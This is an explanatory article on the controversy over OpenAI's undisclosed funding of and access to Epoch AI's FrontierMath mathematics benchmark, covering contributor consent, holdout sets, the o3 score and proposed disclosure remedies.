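# The FrontierMath funding disclosure controversy between Epoch AI and OpenAI

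## What contributors and the public were told before 20 December 2024

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, built to test AI models. Outside mathematicians wrote the problems for pay. Many of them did not know at the time that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had commissioned the original set, owned it and could read most of the problems and solutions. The first public hint of this arrangement came on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its new model o3. Epoch AI set out the main terms in January 2025. The dispute that followed was about how far anyone could trust the o3 score and what Epoch AI had owed the mathematicians.

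Epoch AI says it studies the trajectory and future of artificial intelligence. This work depends on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. By late 2024 the familiar mathematical benchmarks were no longer informative. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark of the same name, pointed out that the top models scored above 90% on both GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. High scores on such tests were also hard to interpret. A later review, *Thinking Machines* (2025), argues that many earlier benchmarks mixed up general reasoning with skill at exploiting templates that recur within a test.

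### Why a test maker keeps its problems secret

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test problem and its answer, a model can produce the answer from memory, and its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. Researchers call this contamination. Publishing a benchmark makes contamination likely, because copies of the problems spread to websites whose text AI companies later collect.

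A company can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by using test scores to choose between versions of a model or method. This is called tuning against the benchmark. Suppose a company has twenty versions of a model, and each has a one-in-four chance of solving any of 300 problems. Their scores will typically fall within two or three percentage points of 25%, and the best will probably be near 30%, although no version is better than any other. If the company announces that score, several points of it are luck, and the model would fall back to about 25% on new problems. Real versions do differ in quality, so tuning usually finds some true improvement as well, which is why a hard and carefully checked test is useful to a developer.

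The usual protection against both problems is a holdout set, a part of the test that the developer does not get. The developer cannot train on answers it does not have or use them to score unfinished models. An outside tester can run the finished model on the holdout set and on the rest of the test, and a much lower score on the holdout set would suggest contamination or tuning. In FrontierMath, the term refers more narrowly to the problems for which Epoch AI withholds material from OpenAI. Epoch AI withholds only the solutions to holdout problems in the original set, but it also withholds the statements of those among the harder problems added in 2025.

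Even with a fully private test, the tester has to send the problem statements to a company's servers to test a model that runs there. The company could in principle keep a record of them, but the solutions stay with the tester.

### From problem to score

The launch announcement described problems from most branches of modern mathematics, from computation-heavy number theory to abstract algebraic geometry, and said that a specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, either a whole number or a mathematical object such as a matrix or a symbolic expression. Epoch AI wanted the answers to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and difficulty. A second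 review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in twenty. That estimate proved too low, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of problems.

Epoch AI now sorts the problems into four tiers. It describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones fit for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level. The original set, Tiers 1–3, had 300 problems, about a quarter of them at the easiest level and a quarter at the hardest. Tier 4 added 50 problems in 2025.

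One public sample in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* defines a sequence of whole numbers that starts 0, 1, 2, 3. Each later term is a weighted sum of the previous four, with fixed whole-number weights of up to twelve digits.

The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. In this number system, two whole numbers are close when a high power of p divides their difference. Continuity means, roughly, that terms at close positions in the sequence are also close in this sense.

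The published solution starts from an equation of degree four. After the leading x⁴, its coefficients are the four weights with their signs reversed, beginning with the weight of the most recent term:

x⁴ − 198130309625x³ − 354973292077x² + 427761277677x − 370639957 = 0

Each term of the sequence is a combination of powers of the four roots of this equation. Such powers extend continuously if every root behaves like 1 when one works with remainders on division by p, because the p-adic logarithm then converges and one can define the powers through it. This condition puts two tight limits on p:

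- The product of the roots is −370639957. If each root behaves like 1, so does the product, and p must divide 370639958, which is 2 × 13 × 1453 × 9811. Only 1453 and 9811 leave remainder 4 on division by 7.
- The sum of the roots is 198130309625. It must behave like 4, so p must also divide 198130309621, which is 37 × 673 × 811 × 9811.

Only the prime 9811 passes both tests. The equation reduces to (x − 1)⁴ = 0 modulo 9811, which confirms the result. A full proof must also exclude smaller primes for which the roots behave differently.

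A model being tested has to submit only the final answer, not that proof. In the set-up Epoch AI has published for its later runs, the model can reason at length and run Python code, up to a limit on the total amount of text. It then submits a Python function called `answer()` that takes no input and returns the result, which here could be `def answer(): return 9811`. The model gets one point if the value is right and none otherwise, even if its approach was good. This makes grading easy and objective, but anyone who already had the solution could get the point with one line of code. The value of a FrontierMath score therefore depends heavily on who has seen the answers.

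### Recruitment, pay and secrecy

An undated Epoch AI advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, sought up to three question writers with a doctoral-level background in mathematics. Full-time writers would get $2,000 a month, plus $300 to $1,000 for each accepted question, depending on difficulty. Epoch AI expected each of them to write 30 to 100 questions and earn about $10,000 a month. According to Scientific American, Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD who became the project's lead mathematician, was hired in September 2024. By the launch in November, more than 60 mathematicians had taken part, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

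The advertisement named no sponsor. It explained that the material had to stay secret because Epoch AI did not want the questions or answers anywhere they had a substantial chance of entering the training data of future AI models. Writers had to avoid any platform that might store the material on someone else's servers, such as Slack, Discord or Google Drive. Contributors were similarly told not to use Overleaf, an online editor for mathematical documents, or Colab, Google's online programming notebook, and not to discuss the problems by email. They also signed non-disclosure agreements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, these agreements covered only the confidentiality of the problems.

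These rules dealt with accidental leaks, not with whether Epoch AI itself would pass the problems to an AI company. Mathematicians who were not allowed even to email a draft had little reason to suspect that it would. The Decoder, citing a post on the web forum LessWrong, reported that most contributors expected the problems to stay private and be used only by Epoch AI. "Most" is a guess, because the post gave one person's impression and nobody surveyed the contributors. However, Epoch AI acknowledged in its January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that many contributors had not known an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some contributors that the money came from an AI company, without saying which.

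Outsiders also took the word "unpublished" to mean that all of FrontierMath was, in effect, a holdout set. Ars Technica reported in November 2024 that the questions stayed unpublished so that AI companies could not train against them. A commenter on the forum Hacker News reasoned that the questions and answers would remain fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test, so a company's only way to get the questions would be the unlikely one of finding them in its server logs. Even in an article about the controversy the following January, Fortune (2025) gave the standard explanation that new and unpublished problems are supposed to prevent a model from being tested on questions that were in its training data.

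### The launch and the o3 announcement

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. It had tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. None solved more than 2% of the problems, even with ample time to think and the ability to write and run code. Epoch AI also quoted two Fields Medal winners who had looked at some of the harder problems. One of them, Timothy Gowers, said the problems "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". The results made FrontierMath seem likely to stay difficult for years, but *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that an AI system solved 23 of 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, in a blind test where Epoch AI staff entered the problems themselves.

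The launch materials did not mention OpenAI as a sponsor. The note of thanks and the conflict-of-interest statement now at the end of the announcement were added later. The first four versions of the accompanying paper also contained no acknowledgement of OpenAI.

Six weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI presented o3 in the last of twelve daily livestreams. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, introduced FrontierMath as Epoch AI's benchmark and the toughest mathematical test then available, made up of novel, unpublished problems. He said that everything on the market scored below 2% and that "with o3 in aggressive test time settings, we're able to get over 25%". This quotation comes from a machine transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. Press reports often print the phrase as "aggressive test-time compute settings", which is probably what Chen meant. Test-time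 compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, and an aggressive setting lets the model work on each problem for much longer or try it many times.

OpenAI's chart showed 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best, but the lower figure came from tests Epoch AI had run under its own conditions. The o3 bar also had a darker lower part that reached only about 7%, and Chen did not explain the shading. Some viewers took the darker part to be the score from a single attempt at each problem, which seems likely because a colleague of Chen's described the solid bars on another chart in the same broadcast that way. A score of 7% would still have been more than three times the previous best.

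OpenAI had run the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* later noted that Epoch AI had no part in the run and that the problem set was a 26 November version with 180 problems, which makes 25.2% about 45 correct answers. Viewers could easily have missed that OpenAI had run the test, because the next item in the broadcast involved an outside organisation. The president of the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, came on stage and said that his organisation had verified o3's score on a hidden holdout set. Nobody from Epoch AI appeared. Chen did not mention that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, or that it already had most of the solutions.

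About seven hours before the livestream, Epoch AI uploaded a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the stream starting at 10:01 in his live blog, which puts the upload at around 3 a.m. in the same time zone. The new version added one sentence, in a footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

"Support" could have meant money, free use of OpenAI's models or technical advice. Readers could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems, or that it could read most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged in January that it had not made the terms on data access and ownership clear on 20 December. It also did not write to the contributors that day to tell them who the sponsor was.

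## How the arrangement came out and how Epoch AI explained it

The arrangement became a public controversy four weeks after the footnote appeared. On 18 January 2025, a user named meemi posted a note on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people worried about AI risks. The note opened with the claim that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, described meemi as an Epoch AI contractor.

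Anyone could confirm from public records that only the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, but other parts of the note relied on inside knowledge that readers could not check. Meemi described the secrecy rules for contributors and wrote that nobody had told the contributors about OpenAI's funding, even on the day it became public. Meemi also believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known about it.

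Meemi acknowledged hearing the most serious claims "second-hand". These were that OpenAI could read the problems and answers and used them for validation, which usually means checking unfinished models during development. Meemi knew of no agreement that stopped OpenAI from training on the problems, and had "slight evidence" that none existed. Meemi also guessed that Epoch AI had promised to keep quiet about OpenAI until o3 came out.

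One reader objected that the word "support" in a footnote did not prove funding. That was a fair criticism of the evidence, but Epoch AI soon confirmed the funding, the access and the promise of secrecy. Meemi later corrected the timing of the paper's fifth version, which had gone online before the o3 broadcast. Meemi had guessed from the matching dates that it came after. After OpenAI denied using the problems to develop its models, meemi also wrote that spreading the rumour about validation had been wrong and misleading if the denial was true.

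At about the same time, Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on the social network X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. Hong heard from only six of more than 60 contributors, and she did not pick them at random, so her report cannot show how common this feeling was. It does show that the complaint was about OpenAI's access to the problems as well as its funding.

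Not every contributor was surprised. In a comment on another LessWrong post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a mathematician who had worked on the benchmark wrote that anyone "reading between the lines" could tell from the start that it had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The mathematician had worried that the work would do more to advance AI than to make it safe, and had drafted an email pulling out, but never sent it and was later glad to have stayed.

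### Epoch AI's first replies

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied under meemi's post within about a day. He wrote that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have "negotiated harder" for the right to be open with contributors, and that it should have made this openness a non-negotiable part of the deal. Its contract had "specifically prevented" it from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3.

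Besiroglu also confirmed much of what meemi had only heard. In the passage that Meyer quoted, he acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions", except for a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, which allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. He said Epoch AI had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training".

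Readers on LessWrong focused on the word "verbal". One offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse to put the promise in writing. A FrontierMath contributor doubted that a written promise would be much better, since it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it and people often train on data without noticing. Another reader answered that breaking a written contract would be a bigger legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. Both points seem right, since a written promise would make a breach riskier for OpenAI without making it easier to detect.

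The promise was also narrow. As Besiroglu worded it, it covered training and did not mention tuning against the benchmark.

Epoch AI described only a verbal promise from OpenAI not to train on the problems, and its fuller statement of 23 January listed no contract term about training. Some press reports have since described the promise as signed. According to The Decoder, the agreement Epoch AI signed barred it from revealing OpenAI's financial support before the o3 announcement.

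Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, then gave a less reassuring account of the holdout set. He wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset, which had allowed it to test o3 in-house, and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score. To do so, Epoch AI was "currently developing" a holdout set so that it could test o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. Glazer personally believed that the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But The Decoder quoted him as saying that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

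Glazer's answer meant that the safeguard was still unfinished a month after the o3 announcement, although Besiroglu's reply, read alone, gave the impression that it was already in place. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet checked o3's score on problems whose answers the company didn't have.

On 21 January, Meyer reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access to FrontierMath when training o3.

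### The terms in the statement of 23 January

Epoch AI published a fuller explanation on 23 January. Epoch AI said that it had approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. It then set out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It can read the problems and their solutions, apart from the solutions to a holdout set.
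- Epoch AI was still finalising that holdout set, which would have 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the statements of these problems but not the solutions.
- Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It may not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement.

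OpenAI had also commissioned a set of even harder problems, which became Tier 4. According to a note at the end, Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, had funded a pilot of the benchmark. An adviser to the project had already mentioned this on LessWrong, and recalled that the early version had focused on olympiad-level math problems until the adviser recommended research-level ones.

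Under these terms, "a large fraction" meant that OpenAI would have the solutions to 250 of the 300 problems. The terms also explain why Hong's six mathematicians spoke of exclusive access. Google or Anthropic could get a score from Epoch AI, but would need OpenAI's consent to get the problems and run the test themselves during development. Epoch AI now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark".

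The statement also said that Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced the benchmark in November, but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI therefore launched FrontierMath knowing that it was leaving out its main sponsor. The contract explains the public silence up to 20 December, but it does not obviously explain why Epoch AI left the contributors to find out for themselves once it was free to name OpenAI. The statement gave no reason for this.

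The statement did not specify whether "solutions" meant full written arguments or only final answers, although a reader had asked Besiroglu about this. A developer could use final answers to check only a model's result, but could use full arguments to check its reasoning step by step.

The statement also omitted how much OpenAI paid. A LessWrong user had estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, assuming about 1,000 problems. With 300 problems and the same assumptions about pay, the range falls to roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. These figures are guesses at Epoch AI's costs, and OpenAI may have paid more or less.

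### Where the accounts differ

The accounts from Besiroglu, Glazer and the official statement did not fully agree. The table compares them on three points. Besiroglu's answer on funding is taken from meemi's later summary of his 20 December post on X.

| | Besiroglu | Glazer | Epoch AI, 23 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Epoch AI have told contributors about a company sponsor? | The contract barred disclosure of the funding source, but some contributors heard that an unnamed AI lab was paying | Did not address this | Yes, it could have told them that an AI company was the sponsor |
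| Did the holdout set exist? | Yes, and OpenAI had not seen it | No, Epoch AI was still developing it | Not in final form, and OpenAI would receive the problem statements |
| Who funded and owned the holdout set? | Independent funding; ownership not mentioned | OpenAI funded the benchmark; no separate answer for the holdout set | OpenAI commissioned the problems and owns them |

The first difference is that the later statement is clearer about the contract, which restricted what Epoch AI could say about OpenAI but left it free to say that the sponsor was an AI company. Besiroglu's reply reads at first as if the contract barred Epoch AI from telling contributors anything about the funding. But he also mentioned that Epoch AI told some of them about an unnamed lab, which fits the later statement.

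This clarification matters a good deal in assigning blame, because a mathematician who did not want to help any AI company needed only that one fact, and Epoch AI could have given it to everyone from the first day. It is less clear whether Epoch AI could have named OpenAI to contributors in confidence. Besiroglu's wording suggests that it could not, but the statement mentions needing permission only for public disclosure.

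Epoch AI's accounts of the holdout set contradict each other. Besiroglu wrote, in the present tense, of a set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", while Glazer and the official statement both described work on it as unfinished. Besiroglu may have meant problems that Epoch AI had already set aside for this purpose, but his readers could not have known that.

The accounts also conflict on what OpenAI would see. Besiroglu called the set "unseen-by-OpenAI", and Glazer promised a test without any prior exposure, yet under the published terms OpenAI would receive the 50 problem statements. Glazer's promise could hold only if Epoch AI tested o3 before handing them over. Sharing the statements does limited practical harm, because a company's servers receive them during a test anyway, but having them in advance gives the company time to work out the answers by hiring mathematicians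 or running a model on them for weeks.

The accounts of funding and ownership are also hard to reconcile, although a company can own problems that somebody else paid for. According to the statement, OpenAI owned the problems because it had commissioned them, and commissioning work normally means paying for it. Either the plan changed between December and January or one of the two accounts was wrong. The statement did not mention the earlier claim of independent funding.

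### OpenAI's denial

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the company's account on X the same week. He said OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and had not trained on data derived from, inspired by or aimed at FrontierMath.

McAleese gave two reasons for his confidence. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems for its tests long after freezing the training data, which would mean they were not in the data o3 learned from. He also said OpenAI had looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after picking the final checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) for the announcement, which would mean it had not used the scores to choose between versions of o3. The denial covered tuning as well as training, so it was considerably broader than the verbal promise Besiroglu had described.

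The timing partly supports McAleese's denial. Epoch AI began building the benchmark in earnest in September 2024, and OpenAI tested o3 on a version dated 26 November, less than four weeks before the broadcast. That left little time to use the finished set to develop the model, although OpenAI could have received some problems earlier. Beyond that, the denial rests on McAleese's word. He was in a position to know, and his claims were specific enough for a colleague to contradict, but outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's records.

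McAleese and Besiroglu both also argued from self-interest that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks are too valuable for AI companies to waste. Training on the answers would destroy the test, so this is a good reason for a company not to do it, but a much weaker reason to think the company would not tune against them. Meemi replied that, apart from marketing, such a benchmark is valuable to a developer mainly as a guide to what works, and expected OpenAI to use FrontierMath that way for future models. McAleese's denial covered only o1 and o3.

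### The apology and the commitments

Besiroglu had already apologised in his first reply. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote, and he said that being allowed to name OpenAI only around the o3 launch was not good enough. In a more reserved statement on 23 January, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had "not communicated clearly enough" about the relationship and should have been more systematic and transparent with contributors.

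In the statement, Epoch AI made firmer commitments than Besiroglu, who had written that it would "strive to improve transparency wherever possible". It promised to give all contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It was also contacting existing contributors individually to answer their questions.

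These commitments covered only disclosure and did not limit what a sponsor could buy. Readers on LessWrong had asked for more, including that Epoch AI give no company access to its benchmarks and sign no further secrecy agreements about such matters. Some were already worried about its next project, a benchmark of how well AI models operate a computer. An Epoch AI employee answered that this benchmark would probably stay entirely private, as far as that was feasible, but stressed that this was not a public commitment. OpenAI was again the customer for the harder FrontierMath problems. Under the new promise, a mathematician invited to write one should learn of OpenAI's role beforehand and could decline.

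## What critics concluded, and the replies

Epoch AI apologised for poor communication, but critics also objected to what OpenAI could do with the problems, and to a company paying for the test used to judge its models. These complaints need separate answers, because whether Epoch AI wronged the mathematicians by not telling all of them about OpenAI's involvement doesn't determine whether o3's score was misleading.

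### Consent

Contributors who did not know that an AI company was paying for their work might have refused or asked for more money if they had. Meemi pointed out that many people accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded mostly by philanthropy than they would from OpenAI. A mathematician who wrote a problem for a few hundred dollars may have considered part of the work a donation to public research. Meemi considered this a fairly minor point, and nobody has shown how many contributors saw their work that way.

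One reply is that a well-informed mathematician could reasonably have taken part. Lionel Levine, the contributor who had guessed that OpenAI was the sponsor and nearly withdrew, later valued working on something with a direct impact, even though it was unclear whether the impact was good. But Levine had considered the likely sponsor before deciding to stay, which contributors who did not suspect a sponsor could not do.

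The sponsor was public when Epoch AI recruited mathematicians for Tier 4, the harder set. Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, described a symposium at which Epoch AI gathered mathematicians to write these problems. It covered their travel and lodging and paid each a $1,500 stipend, and their non-disclosure agreement applied only to the problems. Enough people came to form groups in five fields. However, Asok noted that the event attracted people already interested in AI, and that many mathematicians worry about lending legitimacy to corporate projects. The turnout suggests that Epoch AI could have found willing authors for the original problems even if it had told them about the sponsor, but not that the original contributors would all have agreed.

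Readers on the forum LessWrong also disagreed about why Epoch AI had told so few people about OpenAI's involvement. One suspected that Epoch AI expected mathematicians to refuse to contribute if they knew. Another thought that the staff who recruited mathematicians might not have attended the talks with OpenAI, or might not have considered how contributors would feel about them. Either could be right, and the answer affects how harshly to judge Epoch AI. In both cases, contributors who weren't told couldn't consider OpenAI's involvement when deciding whether to take part.

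### A warning sign or a target

Some people who worry about AI risks want difficult benchmarks so that the public notices when models become dangerously capable. Critics on LessWrong thought that some contributors had written problems for this reason but had instead given a developer a benchmark to improve its models against.

A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* observed that AI research consists largely of trying many things and seeing what works. If Epoch AI alone runs the test, and only on newly released models, the public learns how far AI has come. But if OpenAI can run it at any time on small experimental models, it can also use the results to decide which ideas to pursue.

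Another commenter doubted that this would speed OpenAI up much, since the company could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems. That is probably true, although some people who wrote for Epoch AI might have refused to work for OpenAI directly.

A participant in the LessWrong debate defended the project, guessing that the benefit of informing the world about AI progress outweighed any harm from faster progress. This person also doubted that FrontierMath would affect how suddenly AI capabilities take off, which they thought mattered more than when they do. A critic gave the argument less than a 15% chance of being right, and the defender admitted that they could easily change their mind. Neither side had measurements that could settle the question. The argument also depends on people being able to trust the benchmark, and the secrecy damaged that trust.

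It is also unclear whether Epoch AI ever presented FrontierMath as a safety project. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now describes the organisation as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI. Mathematicians who read this today can consider it when deciding whether to contribute, but in 2024 the sponsor's name would have been a much stronger clue that the work might advance AI.

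### How access could help without training

OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems, but *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* described another way it could use them. Some AI systems use a second model to grade each step of a solution, so that the first model can abandon unpromising lines of reasoning. Testing the grader requires difficult problems with known solutions, which FrontierMath could supply. The post stressed that it was not accusing OpenAI of doing this. When a commenter asked why OpenAI could not set aside some of its own training problems for this purpose, the post's author replied that those would probably work less well.

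Picking the best of many results also inflates a score by luck, and one can calculate by how much on a test of 180 problems, the size of the one OpenAI used for o3. Suppose each of 20 versions of a model would solve 20% of such problems in the long run. The standard deviation of a score is then

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 180) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points. This is the typical amount by which chance moves a score up or down. If the 20 results are independent, the best of them will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, which is 5.6 points. The best version would therefore score nearly 26%.

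This example illustrates a mechanism and does not describe what OpenAI did. Its result is close to o3's announced 25.2% because of the numbers chosen. Real versions of a model also tend to solve many of the same problems, so their scores are not independent, and picking the best one raises the score by less than in the example. This kind of luck could not explain the whole jump from the previous record. If 20 versions each had a true rate of 2%, the best would typically score only about 4%.

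The best reply to the validity criticism is that OpenAI received the problems only shortly before it announced o3, so the finished benchmark is unlikely to have guided months of research on the model. The timing is weaker evidence against OpenAI having used the benchmark to choose between finished versions at the last minute, which could take only days. On that point, outsiders have only the word of OpenAI's Nat McAleese. The timing also offers no reassurance about later models.

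*Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critical review of AI benchmarks, cites an experiment with older language models in which information about a test leaked into a system through a series of seemingly harmless evaluations. It also suggests that known benchmarks "likely guided o3's development". For FrontierMath, this is conjecture, and it contradicts McAleese's denial.

Other complaints concerned how OpenAI presented the score. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of the solved problems were easy, although the best-known remarks about FrontierMath's difficulty referred to its hardest quarter. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on X that about 40% of the problems models had solved came from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle one and 10% from the hardest. Readers were unsure whether these figures included o3. If they applied to o3's roughly 45 correct answers, four or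 five would have come from the hardest tier.

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near, told Fortune that OpenAI had "deliberately structured" the presentation to make the company seem closer to human-level AI than it was. He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business terms with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly, for instance by generating new examples from them. Epoch AI published the main terms two days later, and McAleese denied both kinds of training.

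### Romer's argument about incentives

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer thought Glazer was naive to believe that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. Romer took Glazer to mean that liars are usually found out and then lose more in reputation than they gained by lying. Romer thought this deterrent works in science, where a researcher caught lying about a result used to lose their career.

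Romer argued that it fails in a market where one winner takes nearly everything. A false claim then only has to go undetected until the company has an unbeatable lead. When the truth comes out, customers may want to punish the company, but they have no rival to turn to.

The argument is a good answer to the idea that a company can never gain by lying about a test, but it does not show that OpenAI lied. One benchmark score is also unlikely to secure a monopoly. Epoch AI's funding page lists model evaluations for both Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, so OpenAI still had competitors. A more modest version of the argument seems harder to dismiss. Even in a competitive market, a company has some reason to exaggerate, because a record score can attract customers, investors and staff within days, while a correction months later may get little attention.

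Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. The published contract terms did not forbid such a test.

Romer's objection to the holdout set was more specific. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal reported that Glazer had promised an "airtight" test of o3, with problems chosen at random from a larger batch. Random selection is sensible because it makes the holdout problems about as hard as the rest on average. But OpenAI would still receive the problem statements, and Romer compared it to a rich child who sees every exam question in advance and hires help with the answers. On this view, withholding the solutions to a few questions makes little difference.

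Romer is right that OpenAI could afford to hire people to solve the problems. Epoch AI advertised rates of up to $1,000 for writing a problem, so if a solution cost the same, all 50 would cost at most $50,000. But OpenAI would have to do this deliberately, and the people it hired would know about it. Withholding the solutions still protects against carelessness, such as a file of answers getting into training data, but gives much less protection against a company determined to cheat.

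The set's small size is a further weakness. For a model with a true rate of 20%, chance typically moves a score on 50 problems by almost 6 points. An observer could confidently rule out luck only if that score differed from the score on the other 250 problems by at least about 12 points. The set could therefore be used to detect a model that had memorised many answers, but it is probably too small to detect an advantage of five or six points from tuning.

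### Hidden sponsors in other industries

Romer mentioned cigarette companies only in passing, as an early example of businesses fully committed to dishonesty. Other writers have developed the comparison between AI and tobacco. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and that research funded by drug and soda companies also tended to produce results that suited the funders. This can happen even when researchers are honest, because a company can choose to support people and questions that already suit it, as the tobacco industry did when it promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer.

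FrontierMath resembles these cases in that its sponsor had a stake in the results and readers did not know about it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which also compares the technology and tobacco industries, found that five of an AI policy article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. It argued that policymakers might read the article very differently if they knew. Viewers of the o3 broadcast might likewise have been more cautious if they had known that OpenAI owned the test.

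The comparison fits poorly in other ways. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, and the first scores it published for OpenAI's models were very low. The answers are also either right or wrong, so a friendly tester has less room for interpretation than a scientist judging whether smoke causes disease. A subtler bias is still possible if companies pay for tests in subjects where they expect their models to improve fastest. Mathematics with answers that a program can check may be such a subject, although there is no evidence that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

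Epoch AI also did not depend on OpenAI for most of its income. According to its funding page, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted it $4.1 million in April 2024, several times what outsiders roughly estimated FrontierMath cost to make. Epoch AI also reports there that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

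Branford and Kraft (2026) make the harshest academic criticism in *The Benchmark Trap*, writing that the deal "undermines the necessary conditions for meaningful and trustworthy benchmarking practices" and gave OpenAI an unfair advantage over competitors. They discuss it alongside Meta's Llama 4 models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted that staff had "fudged" those models' benchmark results a little. The evidence in the two cases is very different, because nobody at OpenAI or Epoch AI has admitted altering a FrontierMath result. Branford and Kraft are more convincing on the unequal access, which Epoch AI's own statement confirms. They also argue that benchmarking can do harm through a series of normal practices that each seem defensible. That fits this case fairly well, since taking a sponsor's money, agreeing to confidentiality and giving a client the work it commissioned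 are all common in business.

### What the proposed remedies would have changed

LessWrong readers wanted disclosure, written promises and a ban on company access, which would have addressed different parts of the problem. Equal access is the obvious response to the complaint about unfair advantage.

| Remedy | What it would have prevented | What it would have left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before recruitment | Mathematicians working for OpenAI without knowing it | OpenAI's ability to tune its models against the problems |
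| Written limits on use | Doubt about what OpenAI had promised | Breaches that nobody outside the company could detect |
| No company access | OpenAI testing models in-house whenever it liked | Secret funding, and the chance of a company recording problems during a test |
| Equal access for all developers | OpenAI's advantage over its rivals | Tuning, now by every company |

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and Epoch AI has promised it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing their conflicts of interest. It also points to the barriers that financial firms must maintain between divisions whose interests conflict. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, in which an evaluator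 steps aside from cases where it has an interest. For FrontierMath, recusal could have meant asking another organisation to test OpenAI's models.

Written limits would have been most useful if they had covered tuning as well as training. For example, a contract could have allowed OpenAI to run the benchmark only once on each finished model and required it to keep a log for an outside auditor. Without that log, Epoch AI would have had no good way to check how many times OpenAI had run the benchmark.

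A ban on company access would have done the most to protect the score, but Epoch AI might have lost its sponsor, because a company has less reason to pay for a test it cannot use. Testing is also expensive. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* estimated that OpenAI spent very roughly $400,000 running o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, or two to three salaries at Epoch AI, and doubted that a nonprofit could afford to run such models at their best. Epoch AI is now better able to pay for testing, with a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026.

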